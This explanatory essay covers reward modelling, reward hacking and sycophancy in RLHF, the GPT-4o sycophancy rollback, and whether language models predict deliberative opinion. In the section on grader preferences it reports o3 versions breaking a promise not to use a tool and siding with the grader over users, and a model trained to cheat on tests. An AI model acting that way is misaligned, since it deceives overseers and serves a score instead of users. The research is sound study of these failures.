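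Suppose two random raters agree 63% of the time about which of two responses is better. If they always agree on some pairs of responses and choose at random on the rest, the noise ceiling (the highest accuracy a model can expect when predicting a rater's choice) is 63%. If raters instead split in the same proportion on every pair, that split must be about 75 to 25, and a model that always predicts the majority choice will be right 75% of the time. The ceiling therefore lies between 63% and 75% for a model that has no information about the individual rater. A reward model that scores 70% on such data may already be close to the ceiling.

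People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on facts about the person, such as their job and recent events in their life, and the other didn't. Ten participants judged some pairs again three days later. They chose the same answer 68% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better.

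The researchers tested reward models on only those strong preferences. Existing reward models predicted 58.8% of them on average, and a new model trained on other participants' choices predicted 72.8%. By the reasoning above, the ceiling is between 74% and 85%, though this rests on only 46 repeated judgements. The existing models also chose the personalised answers much more often than the participants did. Knowing more about the participants didn't by itself produce answers they liked better. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised answer in 39% of comparisons and the impersonal one in 42%. When the instructions encouraged the chatbot to use personal facts wherever it could, the figures were 35% and 49%.

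### When the top score goes to the worst answer

A reward model can be highly accurate and still have a serious fault. Suppose the chatbot writes 100 answers to the man with the bakery plan. The reward model puts 99 of them in the right order but gives its highest score to the worst answer, a piece of flattery. The 100 answers form 4,950 pairs, and the model is wrong only about the 99 that include the flattery. It gets the other 4,851 pairs right, or 98%, but a system that always shows the top-scoring answer will show the man the worst one.

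The damage depends on how many answers the system chooses from. Suppose the flattering answer is worth 0 to the man and the other 99 are worth 1 to 99. The table shows what happens if the system draws some of the 100 answers at random and gives him the highest-scoring one.

| Answers drawn | Chance that he sees the flattery | Average value of what he sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49.5 |
| 2 | 2% | 65.3 |
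| 10 | 10% | 81.8 |
| 50 | 50% | 49.0 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 |

Having more answers to choose from helps at first because the scores are mostly right. Beyond about ten, adding more makes the chosen answer worse, and with 50 the man would do as well with an answer picked at random. This rise and fall is typical of overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues saw a milder version when they had reward models choose among up to 32 answers to questions in maths, science and programming. With some of the models, the chosen answers stopped improving or got worse as the number of candidates grew.

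Developers usually train the chatbot on the scores as well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training rewards high scores and penalises the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* measures how strongly the training favours high scores, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the flattery originally had a probability of 1% and scores 5 points more than every other answer, its probability rises to 11% when *β* is 0.5, 60% when *β* is 1 and 99.6% when *β* is 2.

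Real chatbots can write far more than 100 answers, and most possible answers look nothing like those that raters have compared. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that strong optimisation pushes a chatbot towards these unfamiliar answers, where the scores are least reliable. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A test on answers from before the training can easily miss the problem because it contains few of the answers the training will favour.

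### Jargon, vagueness and hedging

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models overrate length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of these features. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature. It then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions had the marks of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority judgment was used.

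Four reward models and three general language models acting as judges picked the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time. Their choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. Reward models conflicted with people most often on vagueness and jargon (more than half the time) and least often on list formatting (around 15%). People were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

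Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at 2,500 examples from the data on which all four reward models had been trained. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used list formatting, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In ordinary data, jargon may often come with real expertise, so a reward model can score well by rewarding jargon. The controlled pairs separate jargon from expertise. The rate of conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% when the researchers added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses.

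Newer reward models have some of the old faults and some new ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including a Skywork model that led a major ranking. For school maths problems, it compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length (about 170 to 180 words) and with a padded version of it (about 480 words). An older reward model favoured the padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

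All five reward models penalised expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored a confident wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

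Fein and colleagues partly corrected this without retraining. They recorded a reward model's internal activity on hedged and unhedged answers, took the difference between the two averages, and removed that component before the model calculated its score. The method also reduced biases about length and answer order. It worked much less well for sycophancy, which apparently doesn't correspond to any single removable component.

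### Fixing one bias can feed another

Penalizing long answers can make a chatbot worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), an overlapping team trained a small Llama chatbot on the scores of a leading Skywork reward model. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). The chatbot's answers got shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. In runs without the penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the changes.

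A chatbot can raise its score in several ways, so if a penalty removes the advantage of long answers, training will favour whatever else the reward model overrates, such as a confident tone. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

They also proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can't reliably detect substitution. Even if the testers know the true value of every answer, two corrected reward models can get identical results on such a test and still produce different chatbots. One chatbot might become more accurate and the other overconfident, because training leads each of them to give answers that aren't in the test. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found that none came with the evidence needed to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected scores to train at least two chatbots, or to select answers from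 them, and then measuring changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. This can expose a substitution only if the researchers measure the bias that grew.

### Correct predictions of misleading ratings

So far the reward models have mostly mispredicted what people would choose. But a score can also be wrong because it correctly predicts a rating that the person would not stand by. Suppose the man with the bakery plan gives the flattering answer 7 out of 10, but would give it 3 after going through the accounts of similar shops. If a reward model predicts 9, its score is six points too high. Two of those points come from mispredicting his rating. The other four come from the difference between his rating and the one he would endorse after checking the accounts, and they would remain even if the model predicted his rating perfectly.

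The reward models in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues clearly mispredicted people's preferences when they rewarded jargon and vagueness, which people disliked. Whether they mispredicted preferences about sycophancy is less clear. They chose the sycophantic version about half the time, as people did, though not always on the same pairs. General language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time, so they greatly overestimated how often people prefer it.

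*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a small bias in the ratings can grow in training. The authors consider questions that reveal a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(*βr*) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting answers, where *r* is an answer's score from the reward model and *β* is the strength of optimisation. When optimisation is weak, the condition is that the agreeing answers have the higher average score.

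For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting answer, Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that raters will choose the agreeing one. When a reward model can match the raters' probabilities exactly, agreeing answers will score higher on average than correcting ones if and only if the average of these logarithms is above zero.

Suppose 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer in every such pair. A reward model that fits them exactly will score the agreeing answer 0.41 higher than the other. If 30% of the chatbot's original answers agreed with the false belief, training will raise this to 39% when *β* is 1, 76% when it is 5 and 96% when it is 10. A slight preference among raters can therefore make the chatbot agree almost every time. In the terms of the competence argument, transfer has failed even though the reward model predicts raters' approval as well as any model could.

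Optimisation can make agreement rarer even when most raters prefer it. If 60% choose agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but 99% choose the correction in the tenth, the average log-odds of choosing agreement are slightly below zero, and weak optimisation will reduce agreement. Stronger optimisation can reverse this, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores may come to dominate. Any increase in agreement will also be small if the chatbot already corrects the belief almost every time, because training then has few agreeing answers to favour.

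Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example by writing "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, selecting a chatbot's answers by score made agreement more common as the number of candidates grew, while on the others it made agreement rarer.

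Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from people's preferences rather than from a failure of reward modelling. Their theorems show that preferences alone could produce it, but their experiment doesn't establish that they did, because it measured reward models' scores rather than the choices of the people whose ratings trained them. Some of the 30% to 40% may therefore be mispredictions. More data of the same kind could correct those, but if the raters are biased, it would only teach a reward model to reproduce their bias more exactly.

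Developers can instead subtract points when a chatbot agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. To apply it, developers need a program that recognises the agreement, which is often implicit. The chatbot may learn to exploit that program's errors too.

Another remedy is to improve the ratings. Liu and colleagues required their annotators to check factual claims with a search engine, and to have a language model run any code before judging it. This brings approval closer to considered endorsement because raters have more information when they choose. It works best when the relevant facts can be looked up. A rater can use a search engine to find out whether the bakery's rent is unusually high, but not whether the man would later be glad that someone had discouraged him.

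### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

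OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which OpenAI thought would help because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, which may have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

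OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

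The problem here seems to be misleading ratings more than misprediction. The tests predicted that users would approve, and the users in the trial did. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 post on its community forum). But OpenAI has not published the ratings, and it made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal. No one asked the users in the trial a month later what they thought of the model's advice, either. The expert testers were probably a better guide because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy, as well as by how pleasant it was to use.

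OpenAI's response fits this reading. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality and behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the figures look good.

### Siding with the grader

A reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the chatbot may learn to predict the reward model's scores. The same can happen with any grader, the process that scores a model's outputs in training. In coding tasks, the grader is often a program that runs tests. As long as the grader rewards what users intend, a model that aims to satisfy the grader will behave identically to one that aims to do what users intend, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them.

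Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users'. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy learned that its grader rewards a compact way of writing loops in Python while users prefer the longer way. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy writes the compact form in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap of 50 percentage points shows that the model follows its grader's preferences. If the model followed its users' preferences, the second copy would use the compact form more often than the first.

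The documents had to give the grader and the users opposing preferences. When the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others shared it, so a model that followed the grader's preference might have done so to please the users.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices between any two of those others changed much less, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to anything they read about an authority. The trend was strong on short programming problems and weaker or uncertain on some longer tasks.

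In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool, but then turned out to need the tool to complete its task. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
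|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early version did. But its honesty depended more on the grader, and the gap between conditions grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

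Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose aims they already knew. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. Models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership showed the expected preferences. One trained to please users did so on short problems but slightly favoured the grader on the other three tests, perhaps because the original model already favoured the grader. The method therefore seems better at detecting changes in a model's preferences than at measuring exactly how strong they are.

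The experiments suggest that a model can know what people want without caring about it. In one transcript, the late version of o3 recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats a broken promise as a serious failure, noted that the tests would fail if it kept its promise, and broke it. Knowing more about what the leadership wanted would not have helped. In another transcript, the model recalled only the grader's preference, so some of the gap may come from what the model remembered at the time. Højmark and colleagues looked for other explanations of the overall trend, including longer reasoning and better learning from the documents, and found none that accounted for it.

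The results are weak evidence of how well o3 understands human values. The documents stated what users and leaders wanted, so o3 didn't have to infer it, and most of the preferences concerned matters such as quotation marks in code. The tests also used intermediate versions of o3 that OpenAI never released. Nobody asked these versions to predict what a user would endorse after a week's thought, and ordinary preference data doesn't contain the answer. To test whether an AI system can predict this, researchers have to compare its predictions with what people say after deliberating.

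## Can AI systems predict what people would endorse after deliberation?

Researchers have far more data on people's first moral judgements than on their considered ones, and AI systems predict first judgements well. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi answers that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. On situations it had not seen, it matched the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 given no examples. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the data, which suggests that the underlying language model had already learned much of what it needed.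 But Delphi predicts only what these crowdworkers say about one-line descriptions. Jiang and colleagues found that it also reproduced social prejudices and knew little about other cultures.

General chatbots did well too. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from psychology studies, and its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 of the scenarios and four models, including Centaur, and got correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. They then changed a word or two in each scenario to change its meaning. In one, a man who had cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". People's average rating of that scenario rose from −2.94 to +0.48 on a scale from −4 to +4, while GPT-4o-mini's only moved from −3.90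 to −3.82. Across the reworded scenarios, the correlations between models and people fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

The original correlations were less impressive than they look. People's average rating for each of the 30 original scenarios was either below −1.9 or at least +2.4, so merely sorting the scenarios into good and bad would have given a correlation of 0.99. The rewording produced cases nearer the middle, which require weighing things up. Newer models might well do better on these, since the models tested were old or small and some of the new scenarios were bizarre, such as one in which a man stops his wife from leaving earth. Still, people mostly need deliberation for hard cases, so we can learn little about it from a test made up of easy ones.

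### From quick answers to slow ones

Deliberation takes time, so it would be useful to predict people's slow judgements from their quick ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, before large language models could help. They asked volunteers how likely it was that various statements were true. Some statements required a rough estimate, made without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others were claims by US politicians and journalists, which volunteers could research online.

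Each volunteer had 15 seconds to answer an estimation question, another minute to revise the answer, and three more minutes to revise it again. For political claims, the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The volunteers gave 18,577 answers to estimation questions and 7,974 answers about political claims. An algorithm then had to predict a volunteer's final answer from other people's answers and, in a minority of cases, the volunteer's own quick answer. The table shows the average squared error, where lower is better.

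| Prediction | Estimates | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| The correct answer, with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| People's average answer, given whether the statement was true | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| Best algorithm, trained on all the slow answers | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm, with only quick answers for 90% of the training cases | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Compared with always guessing 50%, the best algorithm reduced error by 29% on estimates and 10% on political claims. When trained mostly on quick answers, it still reduced error by 19% and 7%, so quick answers had some predictive value.

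A predictor that had every correct answer and assumed the volunteers would find it did worse than one that always predicted 50%. This resembles the curse of knowledge in the exam studies, because a system that is much better informed than people can easily overestimate how close they will get to the truth. Having the correct answers did help when the predictor also had information about how strongly people tend to lean towards them. On political claims, this combination beat every algorithm.

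Evans and colleagues concluded that their data had serious limitations. Extra minutes of deliberation changed people's answers less than the researchers had hoped. They could hardly tell differences between volunteers from noise, partly because half of the volunteers answered five questions or fewer. There were also fewer than 2,500 questions of each type, too few for the algorithms of 2018 to learn from a question's wording whether people would find it hard.

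Today's language models would handle the wording better, but the lack of change in people's answers is harder to fix. To test predictions of deliberation, researchers need questions on which thinking changes people's minds, and they may have to pay for hours of each person's time, whereas the volunteers in this study had eight minutes at most.

### Personas at a deliberative poll

Political scientists have been collecting the judgements people make after deliberation for decades. In a deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, a representative group of people answers a survey, studies balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts, and answers the survey again. It is debatable whether the second set of answers shows what people would truly endorse, but it comes much closer than a thumbs-up rating does.

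*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compared five language models with the 526 registered voters who took part in America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll. Wali and Tayyab gave each model 13 facts about a participant, including party, age, race, education, income and state. The model answered survey questions as that participant, then answered them again after reading a balanced briefing on the policies under discussion, without seeing its earlier answers. GPT-5.1 played all 526 participants on 72 questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash played them on 20. The other three models each played 100 participants on 20 questions.

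The most striking results came from five statements about supporters of the other party ("those people"), such as "They are not thinking clearly." Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 10, and a fall in the average was supposed to mean less hostility.

| Who answered | Average shift after the briefing or the poll |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
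| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

People became slightly less hostile after deliberation, but GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents. Gemini, Claude and Llama predicted a change in the right direction but five to seven times too large. DeepSeek predicted almost no change and came closest to the human result, which shows how hard it is to beat a forecast of no change when the real change is small. GPT-5.1 did better on the 47 policy questions, moving in the opposite direction from people on only 12.

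These averages need a correction because they count agreement with any of the five statements as hostility, and one of the statements is friendly. Agreeing with that one means accepting that "those people" have good reasons, even if the other side has better ones. Wali and Tayyab give full figures for two of the models, so the averages for those two can be corrected.

| Statement about "those people" | People, before → after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
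|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | 5.97 → 5.96 | 4.75 → 6.03 | 6.22 → 5.03 |
| They believe untrue things | 7.67 → 7.37 | 4.47 → 4.93 | 5.73 → 3.37 |
| They aren't thinking clearly | 6.03 → 4.61 | 5.54 → 5.71 | 6.87 → 3.63 |
| They have good reasons | 5.02 → 6.02 | 7.59 → 7.51 | 5.54 → 5.43 |
| They look out for their own interests | 7.52 → 7.17 | 7.16 → 7.83 | 7.69 → 7.82 |

With the friendly statement reversed, people's hostility fell by 0.62 points. Gemini's fell by 1.31, about twice as much as people's, rather than six times as much. GPT-5.1's rose by 0.53, so it still moved in the wrong direction.

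The models also rank differently if we score their final answers instead of their shifts. Typically, GPT-5.1's averages started 1.6 points from people's and ended 1.2 points away, while Gemini's started 0.7 points away and ended 1.4 points away. GPT-5.1 got closer despite moving in the wrong direction because its personas started much less hostile than real people on some statements. Final answers are the better measure of whether a model can predict what people will think after deliberating, and neither model predicted them well. The participants' own averages from before the poll were closer, only 0.6 points from their final ones.

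On these five statements, a participant's answer typically changed by about two points in one direction or the other, but most of the changes cancelled out in the averages. Some participants had presumably reconsidered, while others may have answered inconsistently. A model could predict the average perfectly without predicting who would change their mind.

### Stereotypes or artefacts?

Wali and Tayyab suggest that the models fall back on a stereotype of how a partisan would respond instead of reasoning from the briefing. They call this self-sycophancy, because the model conforms to its own picture of the persona. To test this, they replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on topics such as chess and the history of pasta. GPT-5.1's and Gemini's personas each became 0.75 points less hostile on the original scoring. This supports the view that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal.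 But these articles gave the personas no reason to think better of the other party, so part of every shift may come from putting a long text before the question.

When the statements named the other party instead of referring to "those people", Gemini's shift shrank from −1.36 to −0.34 and GPT-5.1's from +0.50 to +0.24. The version that named the party left out the 200 independents, for whom it is unclear who "those people" would be.

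Wali and Tayyab also had personas judge their own party. If the scale runs the same way as before, GPT-5.1's personas became less critical of their party (−1.09) and Gemini's became more critical (+0.42). Wali and Tayyab read Gemini's result as a stereotype of loyalty to one's own side, but becoming more critical of one's party looks like the opposite of loyalty. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their evidence what happens inside the models.

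The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because they had to reply with only a number, without reasoning first. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. When Wali and Tayyab let Gemini reason step by step, its answers no longer moved in the opposite direction from people's on any of the five statements, though they still moved too far.

The human participants didn't only read a briefing. They also spent time with people they disagreed with, which may well have softened their views more than the reading did. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) uses transcripts from an online deliberative poll called Shaping Our Future to link what happened in each small group to how its members' opinions shifted. Wali and Tayyab tried to imitate group discussion by showing personas comments from other simulated participants. GPT-5.1's shift fell from +0.50 to +0.17, but Gemini's overshoot nearly tripled.

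### Debates among simulated Koreans

Newer models have similar trouble. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, between August and October 2026 in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They first checked whether the models' personas start out with the same opinions as the public. Each model played 640 fictional South Koreans with detailed life stories and chose between two positions on each of eight questions from national surveys.

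GPT-6-sol's answers differed from the public's by 31 percentage points on average, and the other models' answers differed by 23 to 31. Guessing an even split on every question would have missed by only nine points. The personas failed mainly because they agreed with one another too much. For example, all of GPT-6-sol's personas preferred flexible working hours for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of the public. On the original questionnaire, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, while two personas matched in the same way did so 46% to 47% of the time.

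The personas also didn't reproduce the differences between groups. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons in which one group, such as women or older people, favoured a position more than another group. GPT-6-sol got the direction right in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. The average error was 41 points without a persona and 30 with one that stated sex, age, education and region. Adding the life story didn't reduce the error further, leaving it at 31.

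Jang and colleagues then put the personas into groups of six, three on each side of a question, and had them debate for three rounds. After each round, every persona privately stated its position. The transcripts looked like real deliberation, with personas answering each other's points and giving reasons for both sides. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% of the personas had changed sides by the end.

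But nearly as many, 39% to 44%, changed sides when they could see and build on only their own earlier remarks. For five of the six models, the average number of personas on each side at the end was nearly the same as in the debates where they saw each other's remarks. For example, an average of 5.7 of GPT-6-sol's six personas put the environment before growth, whether or not they saw the others' remarks. Seeing those remarks made the most difference on whether to protect the environment through penalties or voluntary efforts, the only question that had divided GPT-6-sol's personas at the start.

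Personas that change their answers without an audience are not necessarily unrealistic, because people can also change their minds by thinking alone, and nobody ran the same control with Korean citizens. A stronger sign that they are unrealistic is that, on most questions, the groups ended up in much the same place whether all six members had started on one side, all on the other, or three on each. The groups tended to drift towards the answer most of the model's personas had given initially.

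Whether personas changed their minds also depended heavily on the instructions. When one line in the first-round instructions reminded each persona of the position it had chosen, the share that changed sides fell from 48% to zero for GPT-6-sol and to 15% or less for the other models. Ratings of debate quality did not reveal this problem. Two other language models judged GPT-6-sol's debates and scored those in which nobody changed sides at least as high for reasoning, respect and responsiveness as those in which many did.

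### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers released the first survey, so Jang and colleagues could create 498 personas from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party, matching the panel's mix of initial opinions. The personas answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

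| Who answered | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for stopping it. They missed the panel's final split by 10 to 29 percentage points. A forecast that assumed the panel's first answers wouldn't change would have missed it by two points.

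About a third of the panel's members made up their minds during deliberation, as the undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. The panel's percentages stayed steady because these members split in roughly the same proportion as those who already had a view. When the personas could also reserve judgement, 11% to 67% did so at the start and 0% to 27% did so after the debate. The models therefore reproduced the fall in indecision, though very unevenly.

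The models did better on differences between groups. In 21 comparisons between groups whose first answers differed by more than five points, they correctly identified the group more in favour of resuming in 17 to 21 cases, compared with 49 out of 110 in the earlier surveys. The profiles now included the party each person supported, which probably helped on an issue like nuclear power. Even so, the models' estimates of each group's support were wrong by 10 to 32 points on average.

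Some of the failure may come from the study's set-up. The panel heard presentations, studied materials and deliberated for three days with experts and moderators. The personas read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, written by Jang and colleagues. These summaries moved five of the six models towards stopping construction, while the panel's information moved it slightly the other way. No real citizens read the summaries, so we can't rule out that the summaries made the case for stopping look stronger.

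The set-up less easily explains how the personas responded to arguments. Jang and colleagues showed each persona an argument against its current position and varied only who had supposedly made it. With GPT-6-sol, 18% of personas switched sides when the argument came from another participant, 34% when it came from an expert and 75% when it had no stated source. The figure rose to 93% when the instructions presented the argument as the persona's own previous remark. Switching would keep a persona consistent with that remark, but it doesn't show that the argument persuaded it.

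When Jang and colleagues asked the six models directly, without a persona, all of them correctly stated that the panel had recommended resuming construction. The recommendation was presumably in their training data, so they were recalling it rather than forecasting it. But their answers show that a model can correctly state a group's conclusion and still get it wrong when simulating the group's members one at a time.

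### Forecasting the group directly

A model might be bad at playing a persona but good at forecasting. Playing a persona means giving the answer one person would give, based on a few facts about them. Forecasting means estimating how a whole group will respond, and the model can use any information it has about similar cases, including how rarely people change their minds.

Simulation has worked better on interventions shorter than deliberation. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated how such samples would respond to each experiment's materials. The differences it predicted between conditions correlated with the real ones at 0.85, a correlation at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Correlation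 doesn't measure whether predictions are the right size, and the version later published in *Nature* added that the predicted effects were consistently too large, much like the shifts of Gemini, Claude and Llama in the America in One Room study.

A simulated population can also look convincing without responding to new information as people do. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) examined interventions meant to change people's views and behaviour on climate change. Errors in the simulated effects varied greatly between interventions, and some effects went in the opposite direction from the real ones. Simulated people also acted much more in line with their attitudes than real people, whose attitudes were only weakly related to their behaviour. A system trained on such simulations would underestimate how often people fail to do what they endorse.

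*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) asked language models, without giving them personas, to predict effect sizes from the plans that economists had registered before running their studies. The results, which covered 3,068 effects in 39 papers, came out after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have learned them in training. The forecasts had small errors across a wide range of interventions. Many interventions in economics have little effect, however, so these errors have to be compared with the errors from guessing zero every time.

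None of these studies asked a model to forecast a deliberative poll. A fair test would give a current model the survey questions, the first round of answers and the briefing materials for a poll that hasn't happened yet, and ask it to predict the final percentages. The test would also have to include questions on which average opinion moves a lot, unlike the question about the Shin-Kori reactors.

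### Letting people correct the prediction

Some systems don't need to predict the result of a whole deliberation because people take part at every stage. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts many statements on behalf of the group. A reward model then predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a better one.

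Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to ones written by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. Its predictions were evidently good enough to be useful. But it predicts only what people will approve of at the next step, just after they have explained what they think, and the group can object in the next round if a prediction is wrong. The experiments therefore show that predicting approval can support deliberation, but not that a system can predict where deliberation will end.

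*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied how chatbots change people's opinions. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, while a control group chatted about travel. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots themselves, and the policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

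The proposals that gained support after these conversations tended to be those that had also gained support in the deliberative polls. The control group's opinions showed no such pattern, so the link came from discussing the proposals and not just from using a chatbot. The six models had about the same influence, though participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

This experiment measured models' influence on people and did not test prediction. It suggests that models can supply considerations that move people in roughly the same direction as a long deliberation would. Ten-minute conversations with real people could therefore be a cheap way to estimate the result of a deliberative poll. The accuracy of that estimate is uncertain, because the link between two sets of opinion shifts can be statistically significant but weak.

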